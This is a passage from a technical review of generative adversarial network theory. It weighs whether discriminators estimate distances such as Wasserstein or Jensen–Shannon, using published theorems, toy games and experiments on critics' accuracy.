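For single neurons, the guarantee is extremely weak in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues bound a close relative of the Dudley metric, whose functions have height and slope of at most 1. Up to constants and logarithms, this metric is at most the neural net distance to the power 2/(d + 3). For 784-pixel images, bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take a neural net distance of about 10⁻³⁹³. A distance of 0.01 therefore guarantees almost nothing, even though a distance of zero would mean the distributions are identical.

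Controlling the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) requires still more of the discriminators. The sum KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) equals the average of log(p/q) under p minus its average under q, so the discriminators must be able to build log(p/q). They can't do this if p or q has no density. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for experiments in which the GAN loss improved while the probability that the generator gave to real data fell.

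Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, got much better guarantees by restricting the generator as well. The discriminator then only has to detect the failures that its generator can produce. If p and q are both Gaussians with the same spread in every direction, single neurons are enough to bound the Wasserstein distance by about √d times the neural net distance, up to a constant. In 784 dimensions, √d is 28. Zhang and colleagues' bound of 10⁻³⁹³ is for the same kind of discriminator, so the whole improvement comes from knowing that q is a Gaussian.

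For generators that are invertible networks, Bai and colleagues design discriminators with one more layer and prove that

W² ≲ d_F ≲ W

where W is the Wasserstein distance and ≲ hides factors that depend on the networks. A neural net distance of 0.01 then means a W of at most about 0.1 times such a factor. The generator with few outputs can't occur here, because an invertible network spreads its noise over the whole space. They prove a similar result for some generators whose outputs lie on thin surfaces.

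These theorems assume that the real data also come from a generator of the same class, which is implausible for photographs. In *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2020) instead assume only that the data have a smooth density that stays above some positive level on a convex region, and that the networks grow with the number of training samples m. The Wasserstein error falls roughly like m^(−1/(d + 2)). For images with 784 pixels (d = 784), halving the error takes 2⁷⁸⁶ times as many pictures, so the result guarantees success in principle but provides little information about any real training set.

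Bai and colleagues also question whether weak discriminators cause the lack of variety in trained GANs. They note that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's samples from real ones. When it can, the neural net distance is still large, so the generator has not reached the low-variety solution that the theorem allows. They conjecture that training stops far from the minimum. I find this the more convincing account of DCGAN, since Arjovsky and Bottou's freshly trained discriminators separated its samples from real ones almost perfectly. But it doesn't explain why variety grew with the size of the discriminator.

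### Generators that no efficient discriminator detects

A larger discriminator would detect the generator with few outputs. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes generators that even a larger discriminator would not detect. The construction uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short string of random bits into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string.

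Suppose the real data are random strings of 1,000 bits, and the generator stretches 100 random bits to 1,000. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A classifier with a complete list of them would almost never be wrong, so a* is practically 100%. If the bits are written as −1 and 1, two different strings are at least 2 apart, so the Wasserstein distance is also practically 2 or more. But every discriminator of feasible size would have an accuracy very close to 50%. The birthday test would fail too, because finding a duplicate would take about 2⁵⁰ samples, or 10¹⁵.

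The generator can be very simple. In a construction by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich, each output bit depends on a few randomly chosen input bits. One version uses five input bits, adds three of them to the product of the other two, and outputs 1 if the sum is odd and 0 otherwise. A small network of fixed size can compute each output bit. Chen, Li and colleagues assume, as cryptographers widely do, that some such local function is pseudorandom. Under this assumption, they prove that no network of polynomial size and polynomially bounded slope can distinguish the output from random strings by more than a negligible amount. They extend the result to Gaussian noise and continuous data, if the data don't cluster around a few points. In their experiments, a discriminator trained in the standard way also failed to distinguish the output of Goldreich's construction from random bits.

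The example is consistent with the earlier theorems because its neural net distance is tiny but not zero, and its generator is not invertible. The result also holds for averages over the true distributions, so unlimited data would not help. Its practical importance is harder to judge. It shows that bad generators exist that every feasible discriminator would accept, but gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find one when the data are photographs. It does rule out a general proof that a low accuracy, even the lowest that any practical network could reach, guarantees that p and q are close.

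### Perfect discrimination from finite samples

Limited classes also bear on the perfect discriminators of the second view. Arjovsky and Bottou attributed them to thin supports that hardly overlap. Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, have what they call a "remarkably simple explanation", which needs no assumption about supports. On a finite sample, the best unrestricted discriminator is

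D(x) = (real samples at x) ÷ (all samples at x)

If p and q are continuous, no two samples coincide, even if p and q are equal, so D is 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one. Its values elsewhere are arbitrary, and it can be flat around every sample, which leaves the generator without a gradient.

Smoothing the samples with noise replaces the counts with sums of overlapping bumps, one around each sample. If the bumps are wide enough, D is no longer flat. But Sinn and Rawat prove that the best generator for this smoothed D still maps the input noise values used in training to copies of the training samples, and nothing determines its output for other inputs.

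Testing the discriminator on new samples can help distinguish the two explanations. If the supports barely overlap, a good discriminator stays accurate on new pictures. If the finite sample is the cause, accuracy is perfect only on the training pictures and falls towards chance on new ones when p and q are close. A larger training set should also make perfect separation harder in the second case, but not in the first.

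A useful control is to train the same network to tell two halves of the real pictures apart. The halves share one distribution, so the network can succeed only by memorising. Arjovsky and Bottou's network sometimes separated real from generated pictures in fewer than 50 steps. If separating the two halves takes thousands of steps, memorising can't be the main explanation for their result.

Existing results show both effects. BigGAN's discriminators memorised their training photographs and failed on new ones, as Sinn and Rawat would predict. The classifier that Rafi and colleagues trained on StyleGAN faces was nearly perfect on new pictures, so a finite sample can't explain its success.

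High accuracy on new pictures doesn't prove that the supports are thin, because broad distributions can be just as easy to separate. Adding a little noise to the new samples and retraining the classifier on noisy ones can sometimes distinguish the two cases. For two parallel lines 0.001 apart, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cuts the best accuracy from 100% to 50.2%. For Gaussians of standard deviation 1 whose means are 8 apart, the same noise leaves it at 99.997%. A sharp drop suggests thin supports that lie close together, while stable accuracy could mean either broad distributions or thin supports that are far apart.

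## The fourth view: the discriminator is a player in a game, and no distance need fall

The previous views disagree about which distance GAN training reduces, but all assume that it reduces one. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, reject that assumption. They accept that a divergence can describe where training ends, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) between the real distribution p and the generated distribution q is zero at the ideal end point. But many paths lead there, and they argue that most of them don't lower JS at every step.

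### Equilibrium and the path to it

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a GAN, the strategies are the parameters of the two networks. If the networks could represent any function, the original game would have its equilibrium where q equals p and D outputs ½ everywhere. The discriminator can't improve there because the two distributions are identical, and the generator can't improve because every sample gets the same score.

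An equilibrium can exist without training reaching it. Suppose every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and a critic gives x the score ψx, with a slope ψ between −1 and 1. The critic's average score on real data minus its average score on generated data is −ψθ. At the best slope, this difference equals |θ|, the Wasserstein distance. If the critic always had its best slope, a generator starting at θ = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 would reach 0 in five steps.

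In each round of alternating training, by contrast, the critic takes one gradient step from its previous slope, and then the generator takes one. Training starts at θ = 0.5 and ψ = 0, again with a step size of 0.1. After 15 rounds the generated point is at 0.01, almost on the data, but the critic's slope is then −0.5, near its steepest, and pushes the point past the data. After 31 rounds the point is at −0.5, as far from the data as at the start, and after 62 rounds it is back at 0.5. Since q has returned to where it began, no distance between p and q, however defined, can have fallen throughout.

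The maximum of V over D need not fall, because each generator step lowers V for the current discriminator, not the best one. The current discriminator still reflects earlier positions of the generator, and the discriminator's next step raises V again. If both players move at the same time instead of in turn, the pair (θ, ψ) spirals outwards, moving about 0.5% farther from the equilibrium at (0, 0) each round. Zhao uses a game with the same equilibrium to show that existence results don't guarantee stable training.

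With a log loss in place of the critic's score, this one-point game is known as the Dirac-GAN. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that simultaneous gradient steps with the non-saturating loss don't converge in it, even when they start near the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps they converge, but the remaining error shrinks only like 1/√t, where t is the training time, so halving the error requires quadrupling t.

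Real networks are harder to analyse. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that strong theory exists for games that are convex for one player and concave for the other, but that GANs usually lack this structure. Their alternating gradient steps can cycle or settle at points that aren't guaranteed to be equilibria.

A generator that made its best reply to the current discriminator could do even worse. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proves that the best generator against a fixed discriminator turns all its noise into the samples with the highest score. In the cat, dog and horse example, the best discriminator gives the cat the highest score, so the generator's best reply is to make only cats. This raises the total variation distance from 0.3 to 0.5 and JS from 0.066 to 0.216. The retrained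 discriminator would then give the cat ⅓ and the other two animals 1, so the generator's best reply would be to stop making cats. One gradient step changes the generator much less than a best reply does. Still, Barnett reprints a figure from other researchers' experiment, in which a GAN trained on several Gaussian clusters produced one cluster at a time and kept switching between them.

### A test where JS gives no direction

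Fedus and colleagues point out that much of the criticism of "traditional GANs" concerns the minimax loss, although the published experiments with the original GAN used the non-saturating loss. They therefore tested the non-saturating loss on data for which the JS divergence should be useless as a guide.

Their real samples lay on a randomly placed line in a space of d dimensions, with normally distributed positions along it. The generator also produced a line and had to learn its position and direction. The discriminator was a network with one hidden layer. Each run had 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator updates per step by default. They scored each run by the squared Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians, which compares their means and covariances, and averaged the scores over 1,000 runs for each setting.

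In one two-dimensional run, the generated line started parallel to the real one. JS is log 2 at every offset except zero, so descent on JS would have no direction to follow. The non-saturating GAN nevertheless moved its line onto the real one. Fedus and colleagues note that a single success is enough to refute the claim that such a GAN can't solve the problem. It doesn't show how reliably GANs solve it, and the averaged results were less impressive:

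- In higher dimensions, with the learning rate fixed, the plain non-saturating GAN fitted the line less well than its rivals.
- With 100 discriminator updates per generator step, it did worse than with 1, 5 or 10.
- It was the most sensitive of the tested methods to the choice of settings.

The parallel-line run shows that JS didn't guide this GAN, but the Wasserstein distance still could have, because it falls as the generated line moves steadily towards the real one. The one-point game is the stronger argument against distances in general, although it is far simpler than any GAN in use.

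Fedus and colleagues also asked whether gradient penalties work for the reasons they were invented. Gulrajani and colleagues derived their penalty from the Wasserstein distance. The DRAGAN method uses the minimax loss and applies a similar penalty near the real data. Its justification came from the theory of repeated games. Fedus and colleagues added each penalty to the non-saturating GAN, where neither justification applies. Both penalties improved convergence on the artificial lines and made training less sensitive to its settings.

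They then trained the variants on coloured handwritten digits, faces and CIFAR-10, with 27 combinations of settings for each. The penalised non-saturating GANs performed about as well as the Wasserstein GAN with a penalty, though they used one discriminator update per step instead of five. But the Wasserstein GAN scored best on the digits and on CIFAR-10 when measured by a separately trained Wasserstein critic, and each penalised non-saturating variant still lost most of its variety on one of the datasets.

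Gulrajani and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison. If the penalty helps without the Wasserstein loss, much of the benefit probably comes from a smoother discriminator. But restricting the discriminator's slope also changes which differences between p and q it can detect, so the result doesn't show that distances are irrelevant.

### The non-saturating loss as a divergence

The generator in those experiments was never supposed to minimise JS, so the failure of JS leaves room for another divergence. Arjovsky and Bottou had already found a candidate. If p and q have densities and D is exactly optimal, the gradient of the non-saturating loss equals the gradient of

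KL(q‖p) − 2·JS(p, q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The derivation has three steps.

1. Split the loss into two parts: −log D = −log(D/(1 − D)) − log(1 − D).
2. At the best D, the ratio D/(1 − D) is p/q, so the first part averages to KL(q‖p) over generated samples. D stays fixed while the generator moves, which freezes the q inside the logarithm. This doesn't affect the gradient, because small changes to that q have an average effect of zero.
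3. The average of log(1 − D) has the same gradient as 2·JS, which is the result for the minimax loss. The minus sign in step 1 gives −2·JS.

Arjovsky and Bottou thought the negative sign "seems like a fault", since it appears to push the distributions apart. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, resolved this concern by rewriting the whole expression as 2·KL(m‖p), where m is the equal mixture of p and q. They call this the softened reverse KL, up to a constant factor. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are equal. In the cat, dog and horse example, both expressions give 0.142.

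If the real pictures are half cats and half dogs, a generator that makes only perfect cats has a softened reverse KL of 0.26 on this scale, while the divergence is infinite for a generator that sometimes makes an animal that never occurs in the real data. The non-saturating loss therefore penalizes unrealistic pictures much more than missing kinds of pictures, which fits the common observation that GANs make good pictures with too little variety.

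Shannon and colleagues checked their result by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of two. They updated the discriminator five times per generator step, for 4,000 steps, and plotted the mean and width of the generated curve. Training approximately reached the minimum of JS with the minimax loss and the minimum of the softened reverse KL with the non-saturating loss. The paths were similar whether they trained the discriminator or calculated the optimal one. In this simple case, with only two generator parameters and densities that are positive everywhere, the game behaved much like descent on a divergence.

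They concede that in practice the discriminator is always somewhat suboptimal, so generator updates don't follow the divergence's gradient exactly. This is close to what Fedus and colleagues claim. The remaining disagreement is whether the deviations are small enough to ignore.

### When the discriminator is exactly optimal and the supports are disjoint

Fedus and colleagues write that the non-saturating gradient doesn't vanish even when the discriminator is optimal. Their example is two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and means 10 apart. With the optimal discriminator, the non-saturating loss gives a gradient of about 10 with respect to the generated mean, while the minimax loss gives less than 0.00001. Shannon and colleagues reply that 10 is the slope of the softened reverse KL, so the example isn't an argument against divergences. They are right. The example also can't show what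 happens when the supports are disjoint, because both Gaussians have positive density everywhere.

In the parallel-lines example, the perfect discriminator outputs 0 at every generated sample and is flat there. By the chain rule, the gradient of the non-saturating loss includes the slope of D divided by D, which is 0/0, so the gradient is undefined at those samples. The theorem about KL(q‖p) − 2·JS doesn't apply, since distributions on the lines have no densities in the plane and KL(q‖p) is infinite at every offset except zero. Neither side's claim covers an exactly optimal discriminator on disjoint supports.

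A real discriminator only approaches this optimum, and the gradient then depends on how it does so. Suppose the lines are 0.1 apart, and D is the usual logistic function of a score s. Compare two discriminators that both give every real sample a score of 10 and every generated sample a score of −10:

| Shape of the score between the lines | Accuracy | V | Non-saturating gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
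| straight ramp | 100% | −0.00009 | about 200 |
| flat near both lines, with a steep drop halfway | 100% | −0.00009 | 0 |

If the scores are 100 and −100 instead, V is even closer to its maximum of zero in both cases, but the gradient rises to about 2,000 for the ramp and stays at 0 for the step. So neither accuracy nor V determines what the generator learns. That depends on the score in the gap between the lines. There are no data in the gap, so the score there depends on the network and its training. This example supports the claim by Fedus and colleagues that a useful signal can survive, but not their wording, because optimality alone doesn't provide that signal.

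Arjovsky and Bottou's instability theorem concerns this near-optimal case. It treats the errors in D and in its slope as independent Gaussian noise, so the gradient contains a ratio of two Gaussian variables, which follows a Cauchy distribution. The tails of this distribution are so heavy that it has no mean and an infinite variance. An average of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, so a larger batch doesn't help. A better discriminator doesn't help either, because the result holds however small the noise is.

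The theorem's result depends mostly on this strong assumption of independence. If D is 0 plus symmetric noise, it is negative half the time, which is impossible for a probability. With a logistic output, the slope of D is D(1 − D) times the slope of s. Dividing by D cancels the factor D, so the gradient is never larger than the slope of s. The gradient can still grow as the discriminator becomes more confident, as it did in the ramp and in Arjovsky and Bottou's tests on DCGAN. But the theorem doesn't prove that the variance is infinite for an ordinary discriminator.

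The poor results with 100 discriminator updates are consistent with this view. The divergence reading implies that a better-trained discriminator gives a better gradient estimate, unless it overfits. But when the supports are thin, extra training can make the score steeper or flatter without making it more useful for training the generator. Shannon and colleagues recommend adding noise at every level of the generator, including its output. This gives q a positive density and comes closer to meeting the conditions of their theory.

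### GANs as gradient flows

A later attempt to restore descent tracks individual samples instead of network parameters. Huang and Zhang (2022), in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, move every generated sample x continuously with the velocity

∇D(x) / (2(1 − D(x)))

where D is always the optimal discriminator for the current samples. They prove that JS never rises along this flow and that q converges to p.

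The minimax GAN algorithm turns out to imitate the flow. Its generator update is the same, up to the learning rate, as the following procedure:

1. Generate a batch of samples G(z).
2. Move each sample a short distance at the velocity above, and call the new position y.
3. Take one gradient step on G to reduce the average squared distance between each G(z) and its own y.

Huang and Zhang therefore describe the two networks as partners. The generator is a navigator that follows the flow, and the discriminator is a calibrator that estimates the flow's direction. This is almost the opposite of Fedus and colleagues' view, in which the two players have separate goals and no common quantity needs to fall.

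The proof requires the real density to be positive everywhere and the initial generated density to be no more than a fixed multiple of it. Thin supports violate these conditions. On the parallel lines, the optimal discriminator is flat at the generated samples, so they have zero velocity and never move. The result also concerns the minimax loss, which engineers seldom use.

Even when the conditions hold, step 3 can make training depart from the flow. The generator only has to reproduce the new positions as a set, but the squared distance measures how far each sample is from its own target. Suppose samples at 0 and 10 have targets 10 and 0 respectively. The set is already correct, but a fit that stops halfway moves both samples to 5. Huang and Zhang argue that this alone can make GANs diverge, and suggest comparing the two sets as a whole instead. So although their theorem shows that descent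 on JS is possible in principle, real training may not achieve it.

### Discriminators as training signals in 2025 and 2026

Both views are still in use. Birmpa and Hall describe most GANs as minimising a measure of discrepancy, and they value measures that are zero only when the distributions match. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) instead analyses stability near the equilibrium. Its method adds a penalty that keeps the generator close to a moving average of its own past. For the Dirac-GAN, the paper proves that small disturbances die out at any positive penalty strength, and the proof doesn't use a distance.

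The clearest recent success of the game view is R3GAN, an image generator from Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*. They chose its loss for its behaviour during training, not for the divergence it estimates. An ordinary discriminator needs only one boundary between real and generated samples, and a generator can satisfy it by moving all its samples just past that boundary, with little variety. R3GAN's discriminator compares samples in pairs and minimises the average of

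log(1 + exp(s(G(z)) − s(x)))

where s is its score, while the generator tries to raise this average. Earlier work had shown that this loss has no local minima in which the generator leaves out part of the data. But Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on it doesn't always converge.

They therefore penalise the squared slope of the score at real and generated samples. The target slope is zero because any remaining slope would push a perfect generator away again. In the one-point game from earlier, this penalty works like friction. With a penalty strength of 1, the generated point is less than 0.03 from the data after 62 rounds, whereas without the penalty it is back at 0.5. A penalty with a target slope of 1, as in the Wasserstein GAN, does not have this effect.

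Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on an artificial dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of picture. With both penalties, the paired loss produced all 1,000 kinds, while the ordinary GAN loss produced 693. With the penalty on real samples alone, training failed for both losses. Their convergence proof does not explain this failure, because it also covers the paired loss with only one penalty. The proof applies only near the equilibrium, but training starts far from it.

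With a modernised architecture, R3GAN had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 2.75 on 256-pixel faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On 64-pixel ImageNet images it scored 2.09 in one step, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, scored 2.23 in 79 steps. Huang and colleagues didn't test higher-resolution ImageNet images or large text-to-image systems. They use distances to judge the results, and mention that the two penalties approximate adding noise to the data, but their argument for the loss doesn't depend on interpreting it as a distance.

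Adversarial distillation, which trains a fast generator to imitate a slow diffusion model, also uses a discriminator. The generator commonly has two losses, one from the diffusion model and one from the discriminator. Even if the discriminator's loss estimates a distance, that distance is then only part of what the generator minimises, and the method can work even if nobody interprets the loss as a distance.

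Drifting models, a family of one-step generators introduced in February 2026, are much closer to the divergence view. Training moves each generated sample towards nearby real samples and away from nearby generated ones, then fits the generator to the new positions. The displacement, when weighted by a Gaussian of distance and averaged over the full distributions, is proportional to the gradient of log(p/q) with both densities smoothed. It approximates a flow that lowers KL(q‖p).

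Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models*, explicitly rely on this reading. They train an encoder, a network that transforms each picture before the comparison, so that density estimates in the new space separate real pictures from generated ones. This classifier uses the same log loss as a GAN's discriminator. They prove that training the generator on the estimated density ratio gives the same gradient as fitting it to the displaced samples. The proof covers only the current step, with the encoder and reference samples held fixed. They also warn that better discrimination within a batch doesn't guarantee better pictures.

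On CIFAR-10, their method lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance of drifting without pretrained features from 124.94 to 12.81. Most of the gain came from the encoder. In a shorter test, training the encoder throughout cut the score from 150.49 to 27.41, and limiting the size of the displacements cut it further to 21.57. Before they added an encoder, the density estimates compared raw pixels, and their accuracy in distinguishing real from generated pictures stayed near 50%, even though the generated pictures were poor. The classifier could not detect the difference or give the generator a useful direction without a better representation of the pictures.

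## Do trained discriminators and critics come near the optimum?

The first three views each define a distance as a maximum over a class of functions: all classifiers, all functions with a limited slope, or the networks of one architecture. A trained discriminator or critic gives that distance only if training finds the best function in the class. Training may stop too early, or it may fit a finite set of samples instead of the distributions behind them.

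The value of a critic's objective estimates the distance between two distributions, but the generator's update uses only the critic's gradient. A GAN could therefore train well even if the critic's estimate of the distance is far off.

### Loss curves on pictures of bedrooms

The main early evidence for the critic's value comes from an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues on bedroom pictures from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs. The critic's estimate fell as the samples improved, even when a plain generator of four fully connected layers replaced the convolutional one. In an ordinary GAN with a convolutional generator, the discriminator's lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) stayed level or rose while the samples improved, and was often close to its maximum, log 2.

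The ordinary discriminator's estimate may have been accurate. JS cannot exceed log 2, so a lower bound close to log 2 must be close to the true value, provided that the bound also holds on new photographs. If the supports of the real distribution p and the generated distribution q barely overlap, JS is close to log 2 for both good and bad generators. In that case, the discriminator may have been near its optimum, and the critic may have been more useful even though it was far from its own optimum.

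Arjovsky and colleagues did not claim that the critic's value was a new way to score generative models. Its scale is unknown, and a critic of limited capacity may miss part of the distance. They also judged the samples by eye and smoothed the curves before plotting them, so the experiment supports little more than a trend within a run.

### Exact distances between finite sets

For two finite sets of pictures, a linear program gives the exact Wasserstein distance W. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, used this to check several kinds of critic. Two of them limit the slope, by clipping the weights or by adding the gradient penalty. A third, the c-transform, needs no limit on the slope. It takes any score φ for the real samples and gives each generated sample y the score

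φᶜ(y) = min over x of {‖x − y‖ − φ(x)}

For every pair of samples, φ(x) + φᶜ(y) is at most the distance between them, so the average of φ over real samples plus the average of φᶜ over generated ones can't exceed W. In practice, the minimum that defines φᶜ is taken only over the real samples in the current batch.

In one test, Mallasto and colleagues trained each critic for 500 steps on two sets of 512 pictures from the same collection, using all the pictures at every step.

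| Pictures | Exact W | c-transform | Gradient penalty | Weight clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 12.65 | 12.64 | 4.21 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 24.78 | 24.77 | 11.10 | 4.00 |
| CelebA, faces | 43.07 | 43.06 | 28.17 | 20.93 |

The c-transform's estimate was almost exact, while the estimates from the critics in common use were far too low. With batches of 64 instead, the gradient-penalty estimate for CIFAR-10 fell further, from 11.10 to 3.59. But 500 steps is a short run, and in a longer test on CIFAR-10 the critics with clipping or a penalty had still not fully converged after 15,000 steps. Part of the error in the table therefore comes from slow training.

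In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained a critic with a gradient penalty for much longer, 300,000 steps, on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The exact distance between the sets was 41.21, and the critic's estimate was about ten times too small. Changing the penalty strength, batch size, learning rate or architecture didn't bring the estimate close to the exact distance.

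This factor of ten is hard to interpret because Stanczuk and colleagues divided the critic's value by the steepest slope they found. They did this because a critic with slopes up to K can overstate W by a factor of K, but a single steep spot is enough to make the result very small.

Both sets came from CIFAR-10. If they were drawn at random, their underlying distributions were the same and the distance between those distributions was zero. The 41.21 would then arise only because few pictures in one set have a close counterpart in the other, the effect that Arora and colleagues described for Gaussian samples. A critic with a value near 4 missed the optimum for these two sets, but 4 is a better estimate than 41.21 of the distance between the distributions.

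In a second test, Stanczuk and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on eight Gaussian clusters in the plane, where 1,000 samples are enough to estimate W well. At the end of training, W was still 6.92 times the critic's value, which they had again divided by the steepest slope. This method therefore fails even in two dimensions, but the test doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the division.

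### Pairs of distributions with a known best critic

Finite sets have another drawback, which is that the best critic's slope may not exist at the sample points. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, solved this by starting from the answer. They chose a critic first and then built two continuous distributions for which it is the best one:

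1. Choose random points aₙ and random numbers bₙ, and let u(x) be the smallest of the values ‖x − aₙ‖ + bₙ. The graph of u looks like a group of funnels, and its slope is 1 almost everywhere.
2. Draw a picture x from a trained generator and add a little noise, so that the distribution has a density.
3. Move x in a straight line towards the centre of its funnel. The result y is a sample from the second distribution.

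Moving x lowers u by exactly the distance moved. The average distance moved therefore equals the drop in the average of u, and by duality no transport plan can have a smaller average distance. So W equals this average, and u is an optimal critic whose slope is known at every sample.

Korotin and colleagues trained many kinds of critic on such pairs to move the spoiled pictures back to the good ones. They scored each critic by the cosine between the direction of its slope and the correct direction, which is 1 if the two match and 0 if they are perpendicular. The table gives their results for the gradient penalty. Its fourth column is a rough prediction, explained below.

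| Pair | True W | Critic's estimate | W + W²/20 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 1 funnel | 58.24 | 212.07 | 227.8 | 0.96 |
| Faces, 16 funnels | 29.78 | 64.38 | 74.1 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 funnel | 29.66 | 66.25 | 73.6 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 funnels | 18.82 | 36.16 | 36.5 | 0.92 |

The estimates are about two to four times too large, yet the directions are nearly right. A short calculation accounts for most of the excess. The penalty discourages slopes other than 1 but doesn't forbid them. Suppose the critic has the right shape and a slope of s everywhere. Its objective, with the usual penalty strength of 10, is

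sW − 10(s − 1)²

This is largest at s = 1 + W/20, where the critic's estimate sW equals W + W²/20. The prediction is within about 15% of the measured value for all four pairs. Real critics don't have the same slope everywhere, so this is only an approximation, but the agreement suggests that these critics learned roughly the right shape at the wrong scale.

The scale error also explains why such estimates can rank distances without measuring them. The estimate W + W²/20 rises with W, so a larger distance gives a larger estimate, but it does not preserve ratios. The first pair in the table is 3.1 times as far apart as the last, while its estimate is 5.9 times as large.

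Other critics show that a more accurate estimate of W doesn't guarantee a more accurate direction for the generator. On the CIFAR-10 pair with 16 funnels, a newer variant of the c-transform method estimated W as 24.36, much closer to the true 18.82 than the gradient penalty's estimate. The cosine of its slope was only 0.09, so a generator would have learned almost nothing from it. The version that Mallasto and colleagues had found very accurate had cosines of 0.43 and 0.14 on the two pairs of faces. Clipped critics had values above 100 on every image pair and cosines between 0.25 and 0.48.

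The critics gave good directions under favourable conditions. Both distributions stayed fixed for 20,000 critic training steps, whereas a GAN's critic typically gets five steps before the generator changes. Korotin and colleagues report one run per setting, and they acknowledge that funnels may not resemble the best critics that arise in practice. On artificial distributions with up to 128 dimensions, every method's estimate of W was unreliable, and spectral normalisation, a popular way to limit the critic's slope, gave worse directions than the gradient penalty.

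### Why accurate estimates led to blurry faces

Mallasto and colleagues found that a more accurate critic led to worse pictures, the opposite of what we would expect if a GAN works by reducing W. They trained GANs on CelebA for 50,000 generator steps and computed the exact distance between each real batch and each generated one. The c-transform estimated this distance closely, but its faces were blurry and looked like averages of many people. The gradient penalty gave much worse estimates but produced the best faces.

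Stanczuk and colleagues got the same result with a stronger architecture modelled on StyleGAN. Their gradient-penalty loss didn't fall as the faces improved, unlike the curves for the bedrooms. They explain that the loss reflects how well the generator does against its current critic, so it can stay level while both networks improve. The loss of a Wasserstein GAN therefore doesn't reliably fall as its samples get better.

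The blur arises because the c-transform accurately estimates the distance between two small batches, and that distance is smaller when one batch contains averaged images than when both contain real ones. Stanczuk and colleagues found that batches of real faces were, on average, 47.91 from a batch that repeated the average face and 39.44 from a batch of cluster centres, each an average of similar faces. A second batch of real faces was farther away than either. A generator that minimises this distance should therefore produce averages, as this one did.

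Stanczuk and colleagues concluded that Wasserstein GANs succeed because they fail to approximate the Wasserstein distance. Their results support the narrower claim that the distance between batches is a bad target. The distance between the full distributions is zero for a perfect generator, so whether it would also be a bad target is a separate question.

Stanczuk and colleagues offer one experiment on that question, using the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance W that needs far fewer samples. When a 20-dimensional Gaussian was compared with itself, 500 samples brought a strongly smoothed version close to its true value of zero, while W would need more than 10²⁰ samples for an error of 0.1. GANs trained with the Sinkhorn divergence still made blurry faces, which Stanczuk and colleagues attribute to comparing pictures pixel by pixel. This may well be right,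 but strong smoothing turns the divergence into a maximum mean discrepancy, so the experiment changed the distance as well as the number of samples needed.

### What BigGAN's discriminators learned

For ordinary discriminators, the best-known evidence of a gap comes from BigGAN, whose discriminator was 98% accurate on training photographs but 50–55% accurate on new ones. Brock and colleagues described the second figure as no better than random guessing and attributed the gap to memorisation. It appeared with every method they used to regularise the discriminator.

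However, the test as Brock and colleagues describe it used only real photographs, so the 50–55% is the share of new photographs that the discriminator called real. Its accuracy also depends on the share of generated pictures that it called generated. They don't give that figure, but they do report that the discriminator's loss approached zero during training, which could happen only if it rejected nearly all generated pictures. If it rejected 98% of them, its accuracy on equal numbers of new photographs and generated pictures would be about 75%, well above chance.

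A forum discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, raised the related puzzle of why a discriminator would call about half of new photographs real. That share should be near 0% if the discriminator only recognised its training photographs, and near 100% if it had learned what photographs look like. The participant who asked the question settled on the explanation that the network behaves more or less arbitrarily on pictures unlike those it trained on.

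Another participant doubted that the discriminators store individual pictures. Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images, so 500,000 batches of 2,048 pictures make only about 3.4 passes through it. Those runs stayed stable for much longer than the ones on ImageNet. The participant suggested that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each real picture and keeps the generator out of it, and that these regions shrink during training. The participants offered no measurements to support this and knew of no test of the JFT-300M discriminators on new photographs.

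A better test would compare the discriminator's scores instead of its labels, by measuring how often a random new photograph scores higher than a random generated picture. A result near 50% would mean that the discriminator had learned nothing that carries over to new photographs, while a result near 100% would mean that it had learned a real difference and only its cut-off was wrong. The published 50–55% is compatible with either result.

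### Data with a known source

Artificial data remove the problem of a limited training set. Tang trained Wasserstein GANs on mixtures of Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions, drawing fresh real samples at every step. The generator's noise also had 1,024 dimensions. After each run, Tang trained a new classifier, called the Judge, for 100,000 steps and measured its accuracy on 25,600 real and 25,600 generated samples. The Judge had the same number of layers and units as the standard critic.

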